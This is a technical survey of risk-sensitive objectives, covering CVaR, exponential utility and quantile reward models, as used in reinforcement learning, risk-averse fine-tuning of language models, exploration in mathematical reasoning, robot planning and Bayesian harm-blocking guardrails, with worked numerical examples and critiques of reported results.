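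Suppose the choice is between a sure score of 5 and a gamble that scores 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The formula values the gamble at log(0.05 × e¹⁰ + 0.95), or about 7.0. The value is this high because 99.9% of the gambles counted as successful are ones that scored 10.

| Rule | Value of the gamble | Chance of gambling | Mean score the agent really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on success | 7.0 | 88% | 1.0 |
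| Keep the environment's true probabilities | 0.5 | 1% | 4.95 |

The second row is Levine's correction, which keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change. The value then becomes r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], with an ordinary average over next states, and the agent is risk-neutral in r apart from its preference for randomness.

Taking logarithms of the rule for Expected Flow Networks gives log F(s) = log E[exp(log F(s′))], which is Levine's optimistic formula with log F in place of V. With R = exp(r), an Expected Flow Network would also take the gamble 88% of the time. The optimism is visible in one of its training aids as well. To avoid averaging over a long list of possible next states, Jiralerspong and colleagues let the network learn the distribution

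Q(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s) · F(s′) / F(s)

These are the environment's probabilities after conditioning on success, and for the gamble they put 99.9% on winning.

A network with no model of the environment could end up with Levine's correction by accident. Suppose it compares log F with the log flow of whichever next state it happens to see. By the argument behind Proposition 1, the squared loss leads it to the average of the next states' log flows, which makes F the geometric mean of the flows. On a tree, that network would gamble 1% of the time. This would be too cautious for a developer who values R itself, while the Expected Flow Network would take too much risk for one who values r.

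In games the difference can be large. Jiralerspong and colleagues also trained pairs of networks against each other, with a reward of e^λ for a win, 1 for a draw and e^(−λ) for a loss. At λ = 10, a move that wins one game in a thousand and loses the rest has an expected reward of about 22, so the network prefers it to a certain draw by 22 to 1, before an adjustment for the number of available moves. This preference may do little harm against a strong opponent, because such lucky wins hardly ever happen. The networks with λ = 10 and λ = 15 won almost every Connect-4 game against a version of AlphaZero that used 25 search iterations per move. But networks trained only against a fixed opponent that moved at random did not become robust players, because their averages, though correct for that opponent, were wrong for a better one.

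### Asking for a high return

Some systems learn the same optimism directly from data. The Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) trains on recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, learning to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward that followed. To use it, a developer specifies a high total reward and the model generates the actions.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows how this goes wrong with three actions. One always gives a reward of 1 and is the best choice, and the other two are gambles. Among the recorded cases with a reward of exactly 1, a third came from a gamble. This would happen if, for example, the data contained every action equally often and one gamble gave 1 half the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will therefore gamble a third of the time when the developer asks for a reward of 1. More data can't help,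 because the frequencies are already correct. If the developer asks for more than 1, the model will always gamble, because only gambles ever gave that much.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a 2022 proof that this kind of training finds the best policy only if the environment is almost deterministic, the data covers expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action.

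The remedy is to condition on a quantity that doesn't depend on luck. *ACT* (2023) replaces the total reward with the advantage, which compares an action's expected return with what the agent could usually expect from that state. In the example with a sure 5, a winning gamble returns 10, but the gamble's expected return is only 0.5. Conditioning on a high advantage therefore leads to the sure 5. The model has to estimate those expectations first, so the method loses some of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive.

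### A cautious plan that reverses itself

Removing the optimism leaves a risk-neutral agent. A developer who wants caution must also decide when to apply the risk measure. They can apply it once, from the start, to the distribution of the total reward (a static measure), or separately at each stage (a step-by-step measure). The two approaches are equivalent for the mean, but they can lead to different actions for CVaR.

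Suppose a fair coin is flipped. The reward is 0 on tails, and on heads there is a choice between a guaranteed reward of 3 and an even chance of 10 or 1. The developer uses CVaR at 0.75.

Before the toss, the worst three-quarters of outcomes include all the tails and the worse half of the heads. Planning to take the sure 3 gives an average of (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 3)/0.75 = 1.0 over these outcomes. Planning to gamble gives (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1)/0.75 = 0.33, so the cautious plan is better. After heads, tails is ruled out, so the worst three-quarters of the gamble include every outcome that yields 1 and half of those that yield 10. Their average is (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 4.0, which is better than the sure 3, so an agent that recalculates will gamble.

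Before the toss, CVaR at 0.75 effectively applies a level of 0.5 to the heads branch, because only half of that branch falls in the worst three-quarters. Recalculating after heads raises the level there back to 0.75, which is less cautious, even though the coin, the payments and the developer's level of 0.75 haven't changed.

The reversal is costly if the agent could have refused to play. Say that someone offers a sure 0.5 instead of the game.

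| Method | Plays the game? | Choice after heads | CVaR at 0.75, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate at each step | Yes, expecting 1.0 | Gamble | 0.33 |
| Commit to the first plan | Yes | Sure 3 | 1.0 |
| Anticipate the reversal | No | – | 0.5 |
| Nested CVaR | Yes | Gamble | 0.33 |
| Remember a target of 3 | Yes | Sure 3 | 1.0 |

Committing to the original policy gives the best result by the original standard. A trained sampler often does this by default, because its policy stays fixed while it runs. The system may depart from that policy if it plans again during the task, for example by searching ahead from its current state with a fresh CVaR calculation.

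If the developer can't prevent this, the agent can at least predict that it will gamble after heads. It then values the game at 0.33 and takes the sure 0.5. This is consistent, but it gives up the 1.0 that commitment would have secured.

### Nested measures

A nested risk measure avoids the conflict by defining each stage's value as the CVaR of the values one step later. Farhi credits Ruszczyński (2010) with formalising such measures for multi-step decisions. After heads, the better option is worth 4. Before the toss, the agent faces 0 or 4 with equal chance, and the CVaR of these values is 0.25 × 4/0.75 = 1.33. The agent plans before the toss to gamble after heads, and it still chooses to gamble when heads comes up.

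Under the nested measure, the agent never revises its plan, but its objective is no longer the CVaR of the total reward. The nested measure is less cautious than the static one in the coin game, but far more cautious in some other problems. Suppose ten fair coins each give a reward of 1 for heads, and the CVaR level is 0.5. The static measure gives 3.77, the average total over the worst half of outcomes. The nested measure values each toss at 0, because the worst half of a single toss is tails, so it values all ten at 0. It doesn't account for how unlikely ten tails in a row are.

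Nesting fits easily into an Expected Flow Network, because the proof that the solution is unique works backwards one state at a time and would still hold if the environment's states used CVaR in place of the average. With 30% misfires and a CVaR level of 0.5, asking for fluorine would be worth (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6)/0.5 = 3.6 and asking for chlorine would be worth 2, so the sampler would ask for fluorine 64% of the time instead of the 60% it would with the average. Jiralerspong and colleagues suggest that flows built from sums or averages may belong to a wider class of networks, but they don't test a risk-averse version.

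### Remembering what the total still needs

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR lets an agent keep the static objective and still plan step by step. Once the formula's target b is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which its return falls below b, and minimising an expectation doesn't cause reversals.

In the coin game, the best target is b = 3. The sure plan then has an expected shortfall of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a value of 3 − 1.5/0.75 = 1.0. After heads, the sure 3 has no shortfall and the gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the agent still prefers the sure 3.

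If rewards arrive along the way, the agent must remember how much of the target remains. An agent that aims for 5 and has already earned 2 needs 3 more, so it may act differently from an agent in the same state that has earned nothing. Farhi handles his driver with a time budget the same way, by including both the driver's position and the time left in the state. The best road can then depend on how late the driver already is. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning can solve the problem with this larger state.

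The task is easier for samplers that receive their only reward at the end, because the remaining target never changes and the state needs no extra memory to track it. The threshold t in Tail-aware Flow Fine-Tuning is this target.

As with t, a gradient search for b can miss the best answer. In the coin game, the best achievable value rises to 1.0 at b = 3, falls to 0.33 at b = 5 and stays there until b = 10, because the gamble is the better action for high targets. The slope at b = 7 is zero, so a search that starts there doesn't move and ends with the gamble.

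### The shortcut that tracks the risk level

A popular alternative, published by Chow and colleagues in 2015, remembers a risk level in place of a reward target. It takes the view of CVaR as an opponent who multiplies probabilities by up to 1/α, and applies it one step at a time:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_{α·ξ(s′)}(G | s′)

G is the total reward, and ξ(s′) is the factor by which the opponent multiplies the probability of the next state s′. In the coin game, the opponent multiplies the probability of tails by 4/3 and of heads by 2/3, so the level after heads is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. At that level the gamble is worth only 1, so the agent keeps to its plan.

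For a fixed plan, this formula is correct. The method of Chow and colleagues also picks the best action for every level inside the formula. Hau and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this can overestimate the CVaR and lead to a bad action. In their example, the method computes a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0. They also showed that there is no limit to how much the agent can lose this way.

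The same error appears in the coin game if we change tails to pay 5 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, and set the level to 0.5.

| | CVaR at 0.5 | Level the opponent assigns after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to take the sure 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Plan to gamble | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Value that the shortcut reports | 2.71 | 0.64 |

No plan achieves 2.71, and neither does tossing a coin between the two plans. The shortcut gives this figure because it lets the agent choose its action after learning the opponent's level. The agent then takes the sure 3 at low levels and the gamble at high levels, so the opponent's best reply is a level of about 0.64, where the two actions tie. But a real agent must commit to one action first, and the opponent can then pick the level that is worst for that action. Because of the tie, the shortcut may also select the gamble, the worse plan.

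*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that a cleverer algorithm of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Its example has three starting levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. To be optimal for all three, an agent would have to take a different action for each, in the same state and at the same running level of 0.5. A single policy that depends only on the state and running level can't do that.

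A reward target doesn't have this limitation. For each state and remaining target, the action that minimises the expected shortfall is the same whatever level the developer started with. One policy can therefore serve every level, and only the starting target has to change.

### Why exponential utility doesn't reverse

With exponential utility, the agent can plan step by step without remembering either a target or a level. One reason is that the tails branch adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so it can't affect the choice after heads. This holds for every kind of expected utility because expected utility satisfies the independence axiom, which CVaR violates.

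The other reason is specific to the exponential. If an agent has earned A and may still earn B, then exp(−λ(A + B)) = exp(−λA) · exp(−λB), so the past reward multiplies the value of every option by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Logarithmic utility lacks this property. An agent with nothing would take a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or 1, because the gamble is worth only its geometric mean, 3.16. After earning 100, the same agent would take the gamble, which is now worth about 5.4 to it. It can still plan consistently, but only if it keeps track of what it has already earned.

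In the coin game, an agent with λ = 0.5 values the gamble at 2.36 after heads, so it takes the sure 3. Before the toss, it values the plan to gamble at 0.85 and the plan to take the sure 3 at 0.98, so it still prefers the sure 3. An agent with λ = 0.1 prefers the gamble both before and after the toss. The preference switches at about λ = 0.32 in both cases. The nested and static versions of exponential utility also give identical values, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them.

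Levine's optimistic formula is exponential utility with the sign reversed, so an agent that conditions on success is also consistent. It plans to gamble and keeps to that plan at later steps.

Discounting can bring the reversal back. Many reinforcement-learning systems multiply rewards by a factor such as 0.9 for every step of delay, which shrinks later gambles and makes the agent less averse to them. With λ = 0.35, an agent one step away from the coin game's choice acts as though λ were 0.315 and plans to gamble. When it arrives, it uses the full 0.35 and takes the sure 3. To keep to its plan, it would have to track how many steps have passed and reduce λ accordingly.

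## Risk-averse training of language models

The token a language model picks is always added to the text, so the environment adds no randomness after the prompt. But some prompts are much harder to answer well than others. A developer who wants to raise the CVaR of the score r therefore has to choose whether to define the tail over the model's responses to all users or over its possible responses to a single prompt.

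### Whose worst responses count

Suppose half of all users ask for a pancake recipe, and the other half paste in an insult and ask for a polite reply. Each recipe scores 9 with probability 90% and 3 otherwise. Each reply scores 1 or 2 with equal probability. The developer has time for one improvement.

| | Mean | CVaR at 0.1, all responses pooled | CVaR at 0.1 for each prompt, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
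| Current model | 4.95 | 1 | 2 |
| Every recipe scores 9 | 5.25 | 1 | 5 |
| Every reply to the insult scores 2 | 5.20 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the pooled version, the worst tenth consists entirely of replies to the insult, so a bad recipe doesn't count as a failure. In the per-prompt version, fixing the recipes helps far more than fixing the replies to the insult. The pooled measure includes the chance of drawing a hard prompt as part of the risk, while the per-prompt measure includes only the sampler's own randomness.

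Pooling also requires scores to be comparable across prompts. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and the standard formula for these comparisons depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score for the insult would therefore fit the comparisons equally well, but the pooled tail would then include every bad recipe. Per-prompt CVaR is translation invariant, so the added constant shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

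### Training on the worst of each batch

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes the second stage so that each step updates the model only on the lowest-scoring fraction α of a batch of responses. The batch contains one response to each separately drawn prompt, so this tail is pooled across prompts.

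The method wastes computation because, at α = 0.2, it discards four of every five responses it generates. It also excludes the best responses from training. The textbook gradient for CVaR weights each kept response by its reward minus the α-quantile, which is never positive, so training can only make bad responses less likely. If the model solves 10% of a set of pass-or-fail problems and the developer keeps the worst half of the responses, every kept response is a failure with the same score, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing.

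Chaudhary and colleagues respond by starting from a model already fine-tuned on good examples and introducing the risk aversion gradually. The first iterations use the whole batch, and the share they keep then falls linearly to α. In the schedules they compare, the decline lasts for the first 95% of training, so the model trains at its nominal risk level only in the last 5%.

Their update also differs from the textbook gradient because it uses PPO, a standard algorithm that compares each response's score with a second network's prediction. That network trains on the same kept responses. Suppose two kept responses score −3 and −1, the quantile is −1, and the network predicts −2 for both. The textbook weights are −2 and 0, but PPO's comparison gives −1 and +1, so it makes the second response more likely even though that response is in the tail. This gives the model some success to learn from,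 but the update no longer follows the gradient of CVaR.

The experiments used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The models had to finish film reviews positively or continue online comments without toxicity. In the table, higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
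|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (one run) | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The risk-averse model also beat Quark, an unlearning method, and DExperts, which steers a model's token choices with two other models. The gains on toxicity are clear, but the ranges for film reviews overlap. These scores are averages over the worst prompts, chosen by the sentiment or toxicity of the prompt itself, so they measure how well a model handles hostile input. A model that occasionally produced something vile in reply to an ordinary prompt would not score worse on this test.

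Chaudhary and colleagues also say that their model does better than ordinary RLHF across all prompts, which is odd for a method that gives up some of the mean reward to protect the tail. Within their own method, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76. It also raised perplexity on a fixed set of good reviews from 46.3 to 48.6, meaning that the model assigned them lower probability. The risk-averse model had probably moved further from its starting point than the RLHF model did. Optimizing harder for reward would raise both the mean and the tail, with or without risk aversion. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence would separate this effect from that of risk aversion.

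### One model with a risk dial

A developer who trains this way has to pick α in advance and retrain to change it. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input. They define CVaR separately for each prompt and average over prompts. They attribute the same objective to Chaudhary and colleagues, but that group's algorithm ranks the whole batch together.

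The training step replaces sorting with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. A small network predicts the formula's threshold for each prompt and risk level. The method doesn't have to discard any responses, and the network retains what it has learned about a prompt's tail between batches. Before applying the formula, the method subtracts each response's share of the KL penalty from its score. As a side effect, a harmless response that training has made much more common than it was in the starting model receives a large penalty and can end up in the tail.

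The researchers made the language model depend on the risk level α by storing five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, which a small gating network mixes according to α. This worked better than writing the risk level into the prompt. They trained at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, on film reviews, toxic prompts and a set of safety questions covering 19 kinds of harm. The table gives CVaR at the lowest and highest test levels, and CVaR at the highest level is closest to an ordinary mean.

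| Policy | Safety, 0.2 | Safety, 0.8 | Reviews, 0.2 | Reviews, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Chaudhary's method at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Chaudhary's method at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Chaudhary's method at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The risk-conditioned model nearly matches models trained specifically for each tested risk level. Each update took about 8% longer than for a single fixed-level model and needed 15 GiB of memory instead of 13, which is much less compute than training a model for every level. On the safety questions, a separate language model used as a judge chose the specialised models' responses in 52% to 56% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues report comparable results with models of 2.8 and 8 billion parameters.

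It is less clear that anyone needs an adjustable risk level. On the safety questions, the most cautious model, fixed at 0.1, scores within 0.06 of the adjustable one at every tested level, so a developer could deploy it instead. It even beats the model trained at 0.9 when the test level is 0.8. Caution can't explain this result, so training at a low α probably optimizes reward more strongly in general, as it seems to have done for Chaudhary and colleagues. The adjustable model is more useful on the film reviews, where the model trained at 0.1 scores 0.11 below it at level 0.8 and the one trained at 0.9 scores 0.38 below it at level 0.2.

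The reported uncertainties need checking. For the untrained model, the four standard deviations are 0.09, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.16 on both the safety questions and the film reviews, even though the safety questions use a harm score that reaches 9 and the film reviews use a probability.

### Searching for bad outputs

All these methods wait for the model to produce a bad response. The better training works, the rarer such responses become, and the less often the model gets a direct signal to avoid them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to find them. Their method is called RePULSe. The second model aims at the distribution

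σ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−λ r(y))

where p is the current language model and y a response to a given prompt. This is the solution of the KL-regularised problem with the reward turned upside down, so it favours responses that score badly but are still fairly likely. Suppose one response in 10,000 scores −5 and all the others score 5. With λ = 1, the bad response makes up 69% of σ. The main model then trains on two signals at once, raising the expected reward on its own samples and lowering the probability of samples from σ.

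The second signal turns out to be a familiar risk measure. The certainty equivalent of exponential utility is −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λr)], and differentiating it gives

−(1/λ) · E_σ[∇ log p(y)]

which is the RePULSe update apart from a constant. With perfect samples from σ, RePULSe would maximise the mean plus a multiple of this certainty equivalent, separately for each prompt. The objective is an old one, and the new part is how the method gets its samples. Drawing from p and reweighting would target the same distribution, but p would need about 10,000 draws to produce the bad response once.

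Zhao and colleagues first tested a case small enough to calculate exactly. A small model completed "This man is a" with two tokens, and they added up the probability of every completion that contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it and reached almost the same average reward.

The larger tests used a model of 135 million parameters generating up to 20 tokens and one of about a billion generating up to 100, with 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. The baselines were PPO, a simpler reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE, versions of REINFORCE with extra penalties for low scores, and a version of RePULSe without the second model. RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step because two models generate responses, so it was given half as many updates. It still gave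 a better trade-off between average return and the share of responses below a fixed score for the larger model, but for the smaller one it did so only where that share was already low. The results were similar with CVaR in place of the fixed cut-off.

The paper's motivation is that a one-in-a-million failure matters when a model answers billions of queries, but its tests are too small to detect failures that rare. The evaluation of the larger model used 10,000 responses from each of five training runs, so a failure rate of one in a million would most likely have produced no failures. The evidence on deliberate attacks is even more limited, since it comes from ten prompts.

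Zhao and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of RePULSe. It makes half as many updates as the baselines. This hardly hurt performance under strong KL penalties, where training had nearly converged, but with weaker penalties RePULSe fell far behind. A better starting model might also produce so few bad responses that the second model would have little to learn from. The method also leaves the developer with a model trained to be harmful, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

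### When the raters disagree

A response may not have one fixed score, as assumed so far, because the comparisons used to train a reward model come from many people, who may apply different standards. The training data usually doesn't record which standard produced each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that ordinary reward models combine the standards by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others.

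Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and rate an answer 4 if it mentions a grant for poor students and 5 if it doesn't. The other 20% rate the two answers 9 and 0. The answer that mentions the grant has the higher mean rating, 5 against 4, but it loses four comparisons in five, so an ordinary reward model learns to score it lower. Ranking the answers by their 0.1-quantile puts it first, at 4 against 0.

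To use a quantile, the reward model has to output a distribution. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and gives the probability that response a beats response b as

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. A response that often loses to terrible answers and often beats excellent ones can't be explained by a single score, so the model learns a large s for it. A second, categorical version spreads probability over a row of evenly spaced scores. Unlike the disagreement in a reward ensemble, this spread does not shrink to nothing with more data.

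The main test used a dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. For each jailbreak, a prompt designed to extract harmful answers, the researchers paired a safe response with a harmful one. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
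|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, judged by the 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, judged by the 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Switching the categorical model from the mean to the low quantile cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without any loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The ordinary reward model's rate was 25.1%, so part of that drop only reverses an increase introduced by the categorical model. Compared with the ordinary model, using the low quantile nearly halved the rate and lowered accuracy by two points. These figures measure a reward model's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect a chatbot trained on that model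 to behave accordingly, but they didn't train one in this experiment.

Risk aversion here means guarding against the chance that a critical rater judges the response. This suits conflicts between helpfulness and safety, where a harmful answer should not be accepted just because half of the raters found it useful. It is a strange rule for matters of taste, because at the 0.01-quantile, any 1% of raters who hate a kind of answer can effectively veto it.

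### Seeking risk on purpose

For mathematical reasoning, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, make the opposite choice. For each problem they maximise

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λr)]

with a positive λ. This is the exponential formula from RePULSe with the sign reversed, so it rises from the mean towards the best outcome as λ grows.

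They build on GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. Their version, RS-GRPO, gives an answer with reward r the weight

(1/λ) · (exp(λr) / average of exp(λr) over the group − 1)

and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the change shifts attention between problems. The next table adds up the sizes of the weights over a group of 16 answers, with λ = 2 for the risk-seeking rule and the sign reversed for the risk-averse one.

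| Rule | Hard problem, 1 of 16 correct | Easy problem, 15 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.86 | 4.28 |
| Risk-neutral | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Risk-seeking | 4.28 | 0.86 |

Risk-averse training focuses on a model's rare failures on problems it nearly always solves, and risk-seeking training on its rare successes on problems it nearly always fails.

Jiang and colleagues argue that this helps a model move away from the answers it already favors. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.6 in 90% of cases, a worthless one in 9%, and the best answer, worth 1, in 1%. One small step of ordinary training makes the best answer less likely, because the mediocre answer is so common that training boosts it much more, and the probabilities must add up to one. At λ = 4, the same step makes the best answer more likely. In their simulation with 100 possible answers, training with λ below 4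 settled at a reward of 0.6, while training with λ at 4 or above reached 1. According to the theory, however, a very large λ slows learning.

They tested five language models on six sets of competition problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt, followed by the percentage solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
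| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The gain over 32 attempts was 3 to 5 points in these rows, and single-attempt accuracy held steady or improved. Methods that optimise the many-attempt score directly sometimes achieved a higher one, reaching 51.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but they solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt than GRPO. Beyond 256 attempts, GRPO fell behind the untrained model in several cases, which suggests that it had mostly narrowed the model's answers. RS-GRPO stayed ahead, except with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues chose λ = 2 as the best compromise.

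### Many attempts and one answer

With enough capacity and training, the two attitudes to risk would favor the same model on mathematics problems, because a model that always answers correctly scores highest whether we count the mean, best or worst attempt. They differ while the model still makes mistakes. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem half the time. The last two columns use the exponential formulas with λ = 2, averaged over the two problems.

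| | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 | Risk-seeking value | Risk-averse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves one problem always, the other never | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves each problem half the time | 50% | Almost 100% | 0.72 | 0.28 |

If a program can check the answers, the second model is much better. The developer runs it 32 times, keeps an answer that passes, and loses only some computing time on the failures. A 10% chance of success on each attempt gives a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.

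A deployed chatbot usually gives one answer, and nobody checks it before the user reads it. Repetition then makes a harmful response more likely. If 1% of responses are harmful, the chance of at least one in 100 conversations is 63%, and a brilliant answer to one user doesn't help the user who got the harmful one. The first model is also easier to use, because people can learn which problems to trust it with. A pooled CVaR can't express that preference because both models are right half the time over the two problems together, so a per-prompt measure is needed to separate them.

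The mathematics results show a small version of the same tradeoff. When RS-GRPO replaced GRPO, 8% of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved, while 3% went the other way. But 3% went from always solved to only usually solved, while 1% improved from usually to always. Someone who can check answers and retry would accept this tradeoff, but someone who asks an easy question once and acts on the answer has reason to prefer GRPO.

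## Where risk-averse samplers help in safety decisions, and what they need

Many safety decisions allow only one attempt, and a risk-averse objective may then be worth the average reward it gives up if the possible loss is severe and irreversible. The mean already weights a severe loss by its probability, and a warehouse that makes a million deliveries a year and can replace its broken robots will end up close to the mean. But averaging over deliveries doesn't reduce the harm to a pedestrian whom a robot injures. The loss also has to lower the reward, because a risk measure is computed only from the reward. Finally, the sampler needs safer options, because CVaR can't favour a route that avoids a hazard if every route crosses it.

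### Planning a robot's route

*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) trains a diffusion model on recorded robot behaviour to generate plans. The model turns noise into a sequence of 32 future states, and a second network infers the action that leads to the first state. A third network, the critic, takes a partly denoised plan and predicts quantiles of the reward that will follow. At each denoising step, *RS-Diffuser* averages the predicted quantiles up to level α, which gives CVaR, and adjusts the plan to raise this average. Because α is used only at this stage, the same trained model works for any α.

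Liang and Yu apply CVaR to all the outputs a diffusion model might produce, whereas Gong applies it to the rewards that might follow a single plan. Those rewards vary for several reasons. The environment may impose random penalties. The recorded reward also depends on what the original controller did after the plan's 32 steps. Early in denoising, when the plan is still mostly noise, the spread in rewards partly reflects which plan will emerge. The guidance penalizes all of this variation, although only the environment's randomness endangers the robot.

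Gong tested the method in simulation on two navigation tasks where the direct path crosses a hazardous region with heavy penalties. The results below are averages over five random seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed. Gong counted time steps spent in the hazardous region, not collisions.

| Method | Point robot: mean reward | Worst tenth | Steps in hazard | Four-legged robot: mean reward | Worst tenth | Steps in hazard |
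|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL (risk-neutral) | −13.5 | −69.2 | 140 | −893 | −1,884 | 1,902 |
| CODAC (risk-averse) | −6.1 | −14.7 | 0 | −456 | −687 | 348 |
| UDAC (risk-averse) | −5.8 | −12.4 | 0 | −393 | −599 | 292 |
| RS-Diffuser | −4.7 | −9.9 | 0 | −365 | −574 | 269 |

All three risk-averse methods do far better than Diffusion-QL, but RS-Diffuser's lead over UDAC is within the reported uncertainty. The risk-averse methods also have much higher means, so Diffusion-QL did poorly even on expected reward, the objective it is meant to maximize. A well-trained risk-neutral planner would probably take the detour too, so these tasks don't isolate the effect of risk aversion.

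A cleaner test keeps the trained model and changes only the risk measure. Gong ran this test with three training datasets on Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that risks a large penalty when it goes too fast. Each cell gives the mean of the worst tenth of episodes, then the overall mean.

| Guidance | Medium data | Expert data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.05 | 305 / 408 | 826 / 1,361 | 319 / 512 |
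| CVaR at 0.1 | 292 / 431 | 793 / 1,409 | 301 / 539 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 271 / 452 | 742 / 1,463 | 278 / 563 |
| The 0.2-quantile alone | 252 / 463 | 711 / 1,491 | 259 / 577 |

Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the worst tenth by 11% to 15% and reduced the mean by 7% to 10%. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between seeds, but they are in the same direction in all three datasets. Gong reports no run guided by the mean, so the total reduction in the mean from risk aversion is unknown.

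Aiming at α = 0.05 gave a better CVaR at 0.1 than aiming at α = 0.1 did. One possible reason is that the planner recalculates CVaR at every step, which made the agent in the coin game less cautious than its original plan. A lower α would partly compensate for this. Changing α may also change the guidance strength.

Some of Gong's other results contain an error. On mixed data for two other simulated robots, the reported mean for the worst ten episodes is higher than the mean for all 100 (531 against 377, and 1,702 against 1,609). This is impossible, and the columns may have been swapped.

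### Blocking actions when theories disagree

A guardrail is a check that blocks dangerous actions before a system takes them. It may have to judge actions nobody has tried, so the main uncertainty is often which theory of the world is correct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

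Their method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction ε of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The harm estimate is the highest on the list:

cautious estimate = max over listed theories i of P(harm | action, theory i)

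If ε is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate for any action.

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's current probability, which never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability stays at or above δ times its prior, which is more than ε. Since the combined probability can't exceed 1, the true theory stays on the list.

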